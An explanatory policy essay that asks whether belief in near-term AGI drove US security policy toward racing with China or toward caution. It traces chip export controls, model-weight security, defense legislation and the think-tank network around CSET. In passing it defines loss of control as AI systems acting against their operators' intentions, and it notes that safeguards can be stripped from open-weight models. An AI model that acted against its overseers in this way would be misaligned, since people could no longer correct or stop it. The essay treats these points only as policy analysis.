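# Did belief in near-term AGI push US security policy toward racing or toward caution?

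## What officials believed about AGI, and what racing and caution mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. Since about 2021, a growing number of US national security officials have treated its arrival within a few years as a serious possibility. In the same period, the federal government cut China off from advanced AI chips and later let some sales resume, helped companies build data centers and find electricity for them, signed defense contracts with AI companies, and set up an office to test AI models.

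People disagree about how belief in near-term AGI affected US security policy. Officials who expect AGI soon may hurry to get it before China does. They may also restrain its development because they think it dangerous. Or the belief may have changed little, and the government would have done much the same for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

### The terms

Officials use the word AGI loosely, so their claims that it is near can mean different things. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that the canonical definition is a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Senator Mike Rounds used a less demanding definition in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI. His definition covers systems "with the potential to match or exceed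 human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A system could meet this definition well before it met Buchanan's, since the hardest tasks may fall outside "most" and a system can have a potential that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted AGI within Donald Trump's second term. TIME took him to mean technology that does economically valuable work and makes scientific discoveries by itself. The scholar Jon Lindsay, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), found definitions of AGI "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new, superhuman form of life. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any person, though in 2026 the White House adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI.

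A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lab trains a model by running an algorithm over a huge amount of data on specialised chips. The result is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Buchanan compared them to the strength of the connections between neurons in a brain, though he stressed that the comparison was very loose. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why officials worry about theft. Some companies, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download, and Buchanan noted that users can then remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily.

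Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Governments can control it more easily than ideas or data, because chips are physical goods and few companies make the best ones. In January 2025, TIME put Nvidia's share of the US AI chip industry above 90%. Compute also needs electricity. Buchanan said the labs seldom lobbied him for particular policies, but told him to get ready and that they would need a great deal of power. So governments can also use chip export rules and power line permits, which look like trade and energy policy, to set the pace of AI.

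Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot reliably stop or correct. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, as when a model helps a terrorist design a pathogen. The distinction matters for competition with China because an American lead may protect Americans from a Chinese government that misuses AI, but it does not directly protect them from an American system that its own makers cannot control.

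A government is racing when it tries to reach or use powerful AI sooner, or to keep a rival behind, for example by speeding up permits for data centers or banning chip sales to China. It is being cautious when it tries to slow, test, limit or make safer the development or use of powerful AI, including its own country's. Some measures serve both purposes. Better security at an American lab, for example, keeps the model weights from both Chinese intelligence and people who would strip out the safeguards.

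Officials also mean different things by "the race". In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House policy adviser on AI, described a contest over chips, models and applications, which the United States wins if most of the world uses the American versions. Others mean a race to build AGI first. Withholding advanced chips from China helps the United States in a race to AGI, but may hurt it in a contest for the world market.

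### Two predictions

One prediction is that officials who come to believe AGI is a few years off will race to get it first. TIME gave the reasoning in January 2025, writing that whichever superpower gets AGI first is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, with new weapons and surveillance tools, new scientific discoveries and an economy that leaves its competitors behind. On that view, coming second is close to defeat, and getting AGI a few months sooner may be worth a great deal of money and some danger. The incentive to race grows as the expected date gets closer. An essay on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, concluded that with superintelligence so close, national security powers could justify "nearly anything" to get there first, including nationalizing the labs and restricting the role of foreign researchers.

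In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress chartered, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and made this its top recommendation, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Critics think the government was already racing by other means. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that under both Biden and Trump the government made itself the "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI, through investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate.

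The rival prediction also assumes that AGI is near, but expects officials to restrain development. The Lawfare essay argued that if AGI is three years away, scientists and policymakers lack the time to develop enough safety solutions. Someone who believes that AGI is near and that nobody yet knows how to control it has a reason to slow down that someone who thinks AGI is distant lacks. Members of Congress voiced this concern at a House hearing on China in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that AI, American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe", and that he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Representative Jill Tokuda, drawing on a witness's testimony, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats.

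Both predictions assume that AGI is near, so which one holds depends partly on whether officials are more afraid of China getting AGI first or of anyone getting it before people can control it. It also depends on whether they think the United States can slow down without China overtaking it. An official who thinks China is close behind will be reluctant to slow down, even if the official worries a good deal about loss of control. The same official can also want both to stay ahead and to be careful. Buchanan told Klein that he wanted to use the lead that chip controls gave the United States to work on safety.

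If belief in near-term AGI led to racing, the record should show measures that speed up American labs or hinder only foreign ones, with officials citing AGI as a reason. If it led to caution, there should be measures that also bind American labs and slow them somewhat, such as tests that a model must pass before release. The belief may also have had little effect on policy. Klein complained to Buchanan that people in this debate say perhaps the most transformative technology in human history is coming, but get "a little hazy" when he asks what to do about it.

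### How soon officials thought AGI would come

"Taking AGI seriously" can describe three quite different beliefs:

- AI matters greatly, for the economy and for war, whatever happens with AGI.
- AGI is possible soon, so the government should plan for it.
- AGI is expected soon, meaning that its arrival within a few years is more likely than not.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, discussed AGI in mid-2025, after leaving office, in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview titled *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said transformative AI within the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that officials had to make policy on that basis. But he denied that it was inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He said he had met the heads of all the frontier labs as well as technologists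 who doubted them, and that very able people made the case on each side.

Sullivan took the short timelines seriously. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had read it, shared it widely and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it entirely credible and others less so. He ranked powerful AI among the most urgent national security issues, though he found the existential questions "too imponderable" to settle for the moment.

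Sullivan describes a planning assumption, which is weaker than a forecast. Governments prepare for wars and pandemics that they think are unlikely in any given year, because the damage would be large. An official could give AGI by 2028 a 20% chance and still think it reckless to have no plan.

Buchanan went further. He told Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems were coming in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", and that the trend lines he saw in the White House looked very clear. But he disliked the term AGI, and he was not sure that a system able to do almost any human cognitive task would quite arrive within four years or so. He did expect "something like that", meaning systems of remarkable breadth that exceed people in some cases and can take over demanding jobs or key parts of them. So he expected something close to AGI soon and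 thought AGI itself possible, a weaker claim than the title of Klein's episode suggests.

Both men spoke after leaving government, and both had reason to present their record as foresighted. Their interviews are good evidence of what they believed in 2025 but weaker evidence of what they believed in October 2022, when the first chip controls came out and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

Congress wrote the possibility of AGI into law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, requires a Pentagon steering committee to form a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. The section gives no date for AGI and, unlike Rounds's bill, does not define it.

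Officials can be alarmed about AI without predicting when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu said that AI had accelerated much faster than he had thought possible (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). He was talking about the speed of change and the lack of guardrails, and gave no date for AGI.

Most officials who have spoken publicly about AGI's timing seem to agree with Sullivan that it is possible soon. They are a small and probably unrepresentative group, since officials who never think about AGI rarely give interviews about it. Sullivan thought that most members of Congress lacked the urgency that AI called for.

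How strongly officials believed in near-term AGI matters because it affects which measures they could justify. A testing office or a planning committee costs little, so it makes sense even if AGI is unlikely. A Manhattan Project or a halt to frontier training would cost an enormous amount if AGI did not arrive, so an official would want to be fairly confident before backing either. If officials mostly thought AGI was possible but not likely, they would probably hedge, and the absence of drastic measures would not show that they were insincere.

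Other officials doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". According to Lichtenberg's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025), Sacks argued that the doomers had expected one model to start improving itself and pull far ahead of the others. Instead, he said, the leading models scored similarly on performance tests and kept overtaking one another, and they still needed people to prompt them and check their output. He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic" and that this could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

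The similar performance of competing models is evidence against a sudden takeoff by a single company. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because several companies could reach it within months of one another. Sacks's point that models still needed close supervision is relevant to the date, but he was describing the models of mid-2025.

Sacks still wanted to win the race. In the post, he praised competition among five American companies because it "helps America win the AI race", and in January 2026 he warned that pessimism about AI could make the country lose it, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials can evidently think AGI is overhyped and still favor racing because they believe AI matters greatly. A racing policy therefore doesn't prove that the officials behind it expected AGI.

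### The policies in order of date

- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order under which the leading labs must share safety-test results with the government.
- October 2024: Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI.
- 13 January 2025: The Biden administration sets quotas and license requirements for advanced chip sales to all but the closest US allies, in what became known as the diffusion rule.
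- January 2025: Biden signs an order to speed up the building of data centers and their power supply.
- January 2025: Trump repeals Biden's 2023 order.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department abandons the diffusion rule.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- June and July 2025: The Defense Department awards contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.
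- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: Trump says that he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
- December 2025: Congress orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI.
- 2026: The White House issues its order on frontier models.
- September 2026: AI companies sign a voluntary White House accord, and the United States and China agree to hold talks on AI.

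## How to classify a policy and tell whether a belief caused it

Classifying a measure as racing or caution doesn't show whether belief in near-term AGI caused it, because officials can favor racing without that belief, as David Sacks did. There is also usually less evidence about what caused a measure than about how to classify it.

### Racing, caution or both

Four questions help to classify a measure:

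- What is it for, according to its text?
- Whose AI development does it slow?
- Does it bind American developers?
- If it creates a lead over China, does the government set that lead aside for safety work?

A measure's stated purpose is easy to look up but can mislead, because officials choose their words partly to win support. A senator can present a safety rule as a way to beat China, and a White House can put the word "responsible" into an order that mostly speeds things up. Officials have a harder time disguising whom a measure slows. A mandatory test before release slows American developers, which a ban on chip exports doesn't. Whether the measure is binding also matters, because companies can leave a voluntary scheme when it starts to cost them sales. Such a scheme may still change what they do, but it is weaker evidence of caution than a rule with penalties.

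The question about the lead comes from the lead-as-buffer argument, which holds that a large lead over China gives the United States time to make powerful AI safe before deploying it. If so, even a chip ban can be cautious, provided that someone uses the time for safety. Buchanan told Klein that he wanted to use it that way. But in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that a lead in computing power "buys us time" and that the country gets "zero points" for time it does not use. He was talking mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work before rivals do. An official who means to use a lead for safety should be able to point to a delay, a budget or a testing requirement.

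Many AI policies get mixed answers, some because they bundle different provisions together. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense authorization act of December 2025. Many of them speed up adoption, while others require standards. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found three aims in the same act. It makes sense to classify each provision in a bundle separately.

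Other texts are harder to take apart. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and told security agencies to adopt frontier models faster, but he also told them to make sure that the models are reliable and controllable. Readers disagreed about what this added up to:

- Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from cautious governance first to speed first.
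- EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties.
- Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* saw growing caution, though it judged the memo together with an executive order from the same week that set up voluntary reviews of new models.
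- Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, wrote separate assessments. Nguyen called the memo neither deregulation nor acceleration, and Horowitz found more continuity than change from Biden's memo.

The memo is hard to classify partly because of what "controllable" means. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. That requirement gives the military more control and the system's maker less, so whether it counts as caution depends on whom one trusts to shut the system down.

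A dual-purpose policy is a single measure that serves both racing and caution, so it can't be split into a racing part and a cautious part. One aim may still matter more to officials than the other. The best evidence of which matters more comes from cases where the two conflict, because officials then have to give up at least part of one.

### Four tests of causation

The timing test is whether the people who decided on a policy, or someone they listened to, believed in near-term AGI before the decision. If not, the belief did not cause the policy. Passing the test proves little, since by 2025 most new AI policies came after somebody in Washington had begun to worry about AGI.

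The sufficiency test is whether older motives would have produced the measure anyway. The US government had reasons to restrict Chinese technology and support American technology long before its officials talked about AGI: China's military modernisation, its surveillance of its own people, fragile supply chains, industrial policy and American companies' profits. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories, was "not an AGI-focused policy at all", because anyone worried about supply chains could support it. He made a similar claim about the chip export controls, which officials had justified by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

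But Buchanan showed only that one could support these policies without believing in AGI. The sufficiency test is whether the government would actually have adopted them without that belief, which is harder to establish. He also called the chip controls "long-overdue", which suggests that good reasons for them had existed for years and nobody had acted on them. If so, those reasons were evidently not enough on their own, and something else made the difference, perhaps the small group of officials who were convinced that computing power was decisive.

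The design test checks whether a policy has features that only someone expecting AGI would want. The Pentagon committee has one, because it must plan for AI that approaches AGI. The reporting rule for large training runs in Biden's 2023 order is a less clear case, because fear of misuse alone could justify it. A positive result is the best evidence that belief mattered, since the usual motives do not explain the feature. A negative result is weaker evidence that belief did not matter, because someone who expects AGI may want the same chip ban as someone who worries about Chinese missiles.

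The final test, the response test, is whether policy changed when the belief grew stronger. If officials became much more confident that AGI was near and the policy stayed the same, the belief probably wasn't causing it. If the policy did change, other things may have changed too, such as the president, the quality of Chinese models or the number of AI companies with lobbyists. A change in policy is therefore stronger evidence that the belief caused it when little else changed around the same time.

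Counting how many tests a measure passes would be a mistake, because some tests are more informative than others. If a measure passes the timing and response tests, but its design is not unusual and older motives explain it well, belief in near-term AGI may have had no effect on it.

### A worked example: protecting model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a policy research organization, examined how to stop people from stealing the weights of frontier models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and people from national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to military takeover. They also defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one before. The highest is meant to withstand rare operations by the best-resourced states.

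Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A Chinese lab that stole the weights would get the model without paying to train it, and a terrorist group could use it without restrictions or monitoring. Weight security therefore both protects a lead and keeps dangerous models from spreading.

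In autumn 2026 Representative Ro Khanna gave both reasons in one sentence when he wrote to five American companies. He said that theft of advanced model weights by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

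In the defense act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements, including for model weights, for contractors that develop or host AI for it (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Congress also ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance for protecting AI from theft (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025).

**What is it for?** Section 6601 is mainly about rivals. It addresses theft by "nation-state adversaries" and requires the NSA to identify which parts of the AI supply chain would help those adversaries make progress. It does not mention terrorists or criminals, though good guidance would hinder them too. Section 1513 is broader because it bases the required security on how much harm would follow if someone stole or tampered with the system.

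**Whose development does it slow?** It slows foreign developers who would otherwise copy American models, but not those who train their own. It also doesn't affect models whose makers publish the weights, which RAND left out because guarding one copy is pointless once everyone can download another. Companies can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation, without access to the better model's weights. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that in July 2026 the White House science adviser said the government had evidence that the Chinese company Moonshot had done this with American models. China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

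Strong security slows American labs too. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up report on protecting research ideas, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the top two security levels may require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They expected protecting ideas to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, which a company can keep in one place.

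How much security someone should want for model weights depends on their aim. Someone who cares only about the American lead should stop adding security once it shortens that lead more than theft would, while someone who fears that dangerous models will spread should be willing to go further. In Section 1513, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Such instructions are ordinary, but this one does suggest that Congress wanted caution only up to a point.

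**Does it bind American developers?** Section 1513 does so only partly, because it covers only companies with Pentagon contracts and only the AI involved in those contracts. The NSA's guidance is advice, and Trump's June 2026 memo offers security partnerships to "willing" companies. None of these measures requires a lab without defense contracts to take precautions. *After Mythos*, published in 2026 by the think tank IAPS, argued that most frontier companies remained vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

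**Does the government use its lead to make time for safety?** Neither section provides for this. Trump's memo directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, but also to deploy the newest models quickly, so it doesn't reserve any time for that research.

Weight security is therefore dual-purpose, and in these federal versions protecting the lead seems to come first.

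The timing is consistent with the belief having caused the policy. The main RAND report came out in 2024. That October, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, Biden directed agencies in his memorandum to help AI companies get counterintelligence information. Congress acted more than a year later. By then, several people who had worked on AI policy expected very powerful systems soon.

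Older motives are probably enough to explain why Congress acted at all. Companies have always wanted to protect trade secrets, and the Pentagon already had cybersecurity rules for contractors, which Section 1513 requires it to extend. Mint's *AI national security threat* described two cases of a familiar kind from 2026. A court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Both cases came after Congress passed the law, so they can't have caused it, but people could want to prevent such acts without expecting AGI.

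Older motives do less to explain how much security people asked for, because commercial companies do not usually prepare for the best operations of a foreign intelligence service. RAND argued that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would need investments "starting today", far beyond what companies were on course to make. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly for national security within two years, and gave biological weapons as an example, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. This is a belief that dangerous AI is near, which is weaker than a belief in AGI but leads to much the same security advice.

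The law's design offers little evidence that belief in AGI caused it. Section 1513 calls for the strictest protection, similar to that of the government's own national security systems, for the most capable AI. But neither section mentions AGI, although Congress used the term elsewhere in the same act. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (AGORA, 2025), a bill that would have had the NSA write a security playbook, came closer to reflecting such a belief. The House version, as congress.wiki gives it, covers AI that would pose a "grave national security threat" if stolen. That wording concerns the danger of the model itself as well as a rival's progress. Still, a model could pose a grave threat by being very good at hacking and fall well short of AGI.

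The government's response has been mixed. Federal help for companies grew from counterintelligence information in 2024 to joint exercises, personnel vetting and data center security in the June 2026 memo. But when the government rescinded the diffusion rule in 2025, it also dropped a control on exporting certain model weights, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Worry about Chinese copying also grew along with AI capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Such copying is reason enough to tighten security, whatever one thinks about AGI.

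Belief that powerful AI would arrive soon probably led experts to recommend stronger protection, but the case that it caused Congress to act is weak.

### Limits of the evidence

Much of the relevant evidence is secret. Trump's June 2026 memo provides for a classified annex, and the House report on Chinese models has one. Under the executive order from the same month, agencies use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The secrecy could hide a fear of AGI that officials did not want to admit publicly, or equally an ordinary spy case that explains a measure better than AGI does. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said they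 knew of advanced state attacks, the vast majority of which victims and governments never disclosed.

Memory is also unreliable, because people who turn out to be right tend to forget how unsure they were. In late 2025 Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many of the hypotheses he had held in 2021 "have come true". He may well be right, but documents from the time are better evidence of what he believed then. Buchanan mentioned an article he published in summer 2020, which argued that the United States should pay more attention to computing power and less to data. The article supports his claim to have seen the importance of chips early, though it doesn't show that he expected AGI.

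Cases are hardest to judge when officials had several motives at once. If fear of China's military and belief in AGI were each enough to produce a measure, removing either one would leave the measure in place, and the sufficiency test would wrongly rule out both as causes. The officials may not know which of their reasons was decisive. It can help to ask a narrower question, such as why the measure came in one year rather than another, or why it was stricter than the older motives required.

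## AI safety advocates and the idea of a race with China

Some of the people who argued for keeping advanced chips from China had worried for years that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Many were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and ranks advanced AI among the greatest dangers. Critics on the left hold them partly responsible for US policy toward China. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) described longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, as key players in Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict chip sales to China. If that is right, people whose fear of AI should have made them cautious helped start a race.

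There are at least three views of what happened:

- AI safety advocates created the idea of an AI race with China.
- China hawks and technology companies already had the idea, and the advocates used it.
- The advocates argued that AI was dangerous and powerful, and hawks and companies took over their arguments for other ends.

These can each be true of different people or different years.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank

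In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to Georgetown University. The grant paid for the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank led by Jason Matheny. Matheny had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

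Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant were close to the opposite of a case for racing. On its public grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation said that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. It thought that "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make the risks from AI much worse, and that better-informed officials might avoid that.

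Funders naturally describe their motives favorably, but the foundation probably did not write its explanation to answer critics of the chip controls. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) linked to the grant page on the day Georgetown announced the gift, more than three years before the controls.

CSET also wrote about keeping a lead in AI from the beginning. In a letter of 10 January 2019 to the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, CSET (2019) warned of substantial risks to national and global security if democratic nations lost that lead. The department had asked in November 2018 for comments on controlling emerging technologies, so the first Trump administration was already considering export controls on AI before CSET offered its advice.

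### What the 2020 papers recommended

CSET's advice was mainly about which controls would work. Flynn (2020) wrote in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that restrictions on general-purpose AI software would fail, because companies already gave the software away, and would hurt American research. He thought chipmaking equipment was a much better target, because a few firms in allied countries made nearly all of it and a single machine of the most advanced kind, which prints circuit patterns with light, cost $116 million.

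Flynn opposed broader controls on the chips themselves for the time being. If China could still buy chipmaking equipment, he argued, a chip ban would push it to make its own chips. He gave the example of the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used domestic ones, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) worked out the equipment proposal in more detail in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Khan and Flynn estimated that denying China this equipment would reduce its share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. But they wanted the democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial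 use. That would weaken China's incentive to build its own industry, and the sellers could still refuse to supply the Chinese military and surveillance agencies.

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why chips matter in another CSET paper that April, *AI Chips*. They wrote that training a leading AI system could take a month and cost $100 million, and that older or general-purpose chips could multiply the cost by a factor of tens to thousands. A country without the best chips would therefore struggle to stay at the frontier, even if it had good researchers and free software.

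The October 2022 controls only partly matched what these papers recommended. The government restricted chipmaking equipment, as CSET's researchers had advised, but it also cut off the best chips for civilian buyers in China, whom Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep supplying. Flynn's objection was weaker by then, because he had opposed chip controls without equipment controls and the government imposed both. The researchers may also have changed their minds by 2022. Still, the papers don't support the claim in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) that the controls gave "every indication" of careful direction by CSET.

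Khan and Flynn also did not base their case on AGI. They wrote about hypersonic weapons, nuclear weapons design, surveillance and the leverage that chip exports gave democracies over China. Those may have been their real reasons, or they may have chosen ones that officials would accept. A paper on CSET's site about chip supply chains did mention safety, claiming that allied control of chip production could ensure that AI was "developed and deployed safely and ethically". That assumes that whoever controls the chips will insist on safety, which a chip ban can't guarantee.

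### The money and the people

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, bringing its three grants to about $102 million. Matheny and Ben Buchanan, who was on CSET's founding team, went to work on technology policy in the Biden White House. Matheny later became head of RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. RAND published the report on protecting model weights in 2024.

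The people involved knew one another well. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), an Oxford report on the tools the US government could use to shape AI. The report thanks Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for the foundation, and gives particular thanks to Remco Zwetsloot, who later founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

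Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year jobs in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was its initial funder, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Horizon's current and former fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, on congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that an Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that the organization "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

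Critics accused this network of quite different things. Politico, as quoted in Fortune (2023), warned that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Jacobin argued that the network was starting a cold war. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that AI companies were using such fellows to write anti-competitive policy from inside the government. All three could be partly right, but we evidently can't infer much about which policy a fellow favored from who paid the fellow's salary.

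The grants, jobs and papers are documented, but they are weak evidence that the money decided what officials did. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government documents to show that Matheny had hired Buchanan from CSET. It also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that he had worked his entire career to make sure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI and that the technology was safe.

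The Examiner also raised a possible financial motive. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported the chip controls. In 2025 he moved his stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A stake in Anthropic can't explain CSET's 2020 recommendations, because the company did not yet exist.

### The case for a democratic lead

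CSET's early papers treated AI as one of several technologies that depend on advanced chips. By 2024, some writers in AI safety were arguing for a US lead over China specifically because they expected AGI soon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that year in his essay "Situational Awareness". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he expected China's rulers to realize AGI's importance, and he believed the free world might not survive if they got it first. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy. He wanted a lead partly because he thought nobody yet knew how to control superintelligence. He argued that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of two months, would let a country pause to solve safety problems at the most dangerous stage.

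The lead-as-buffer argument depends on whether the leader would really pause. The leader would give up a lot by pausing, and may not know how far behind its rival is. Fast American progress may also make China try harder, which could leave the lead smaller than planned. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge before the end of the decade, which would at least give someone the authority to order a pause. Soon afterwards he also had money at stake, through a hedge fund he started that invested in chips, energy and data centers. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) put the fund at $45 billion and reported that it collapsed in July 2026.

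Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a lead for a somewhat different reason. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies, while those that refused would face a superior military.

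In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei argued the opposite in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". Anthropic's head of national security policy repeated the reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, saying that China had excellent engineers, electricity and capital, and lacked only the hardware. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by about 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, he argued, the democracies might have such AI to themselves for a while and perhaps turn a short lead into a lasting one.

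Such a lead wouldn't by itself prevent loss of control. In 2017, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Amodei warned that a US-China AI race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". That warning may be compatible with his support for a large US lead. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the United States should not try to make this a close race, and someone who fears a close race could want either no race or a very large lead. But Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so chip controls would suit its business even if Amodei were wrong about safety.

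"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) had an unusual group of authors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, had chaired a national commission on AI. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a defense contractor, and had recently bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

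The three nevertheless argued against a crash program to reach superintelligence first. They reasoned that if one country seemed about to monopolize superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centers. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hoped it would discourage everyone from a reckless bid for dominance. They still wanted the United States to compete, particularly by making more AI chips at home, and to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

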